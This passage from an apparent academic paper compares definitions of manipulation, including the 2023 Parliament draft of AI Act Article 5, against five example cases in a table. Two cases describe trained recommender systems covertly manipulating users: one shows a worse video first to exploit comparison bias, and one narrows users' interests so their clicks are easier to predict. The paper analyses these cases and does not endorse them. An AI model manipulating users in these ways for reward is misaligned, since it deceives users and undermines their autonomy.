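- **Inflated rating:** An employee changes an accurate 3.1 stars to 4.8. Through anchoring, this raises Ana's own rating but doesn't change her tastes.
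- **Comparison-bias slate:** A system trained on clicks from one slate at a time has learned to show a slightly worse video first, so that the next one looks better. Ana doesn't notice, and her tastes stay the same.
- **News reader:** Editors choose accurate reports to keep readers informed, and software sends Ana those about her area. She learns that her river is polluted and no longer wants to swim in it.
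- **Maths tutor:** The system earns rewards for pupils' later test scores, and the pupils know that it chooses exercises to help them learn.
- **Predictable users:** A system that earns rewards for clicks over several months has learned to narrow its users' interests, which makes their clicks easier to predict. The users don't know this.

In the table, a trained system counts as having intent if it behaves as though it were planning, in the sense described above. This assumption matters most for hidden influence, because Susser and colleagues developed their definition mainly with human manipulators in mind.

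The maths tutor and the system that makes users predictable both gain by changing people, so a definition based only on incentives treats them alike. Definitions that require covertness can distinguish them, but only if users don't know what the system is doing. If the system explained exactly how it was narrowing their interests and they agreed to continue, it would no longer be manipulating them under those definitions.

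| Definition | Inflated rating | Comparison-bias slate | News reader | Maths tutor | Predictable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified displayed rating | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Significant change in preferences | No | No | Yes | Only if tastes change | Yes |
| Change in preferences that raises revenue | No | No | Only if revenue rises | Only if tastes change and revenue rises | Yes |
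| Exploited weakness in judgement | Yes, by the employee | Yes | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Change in preferences that the user doesn't want | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Incentive to change the user's later interests or knowledge | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any intentional influence | Yes, by the employee | Yes | Yes, by the editors | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive, intent and covertness together | Not by the algorithm | Yes | No | No | Yes |
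| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Yes, by the employee | Yes | No | No | Only if it exploits a weakness |
| Careless influence | Yes, by the employee | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Parliament's 2023 draft of Article 5 | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | No | No | Only with significant harm |
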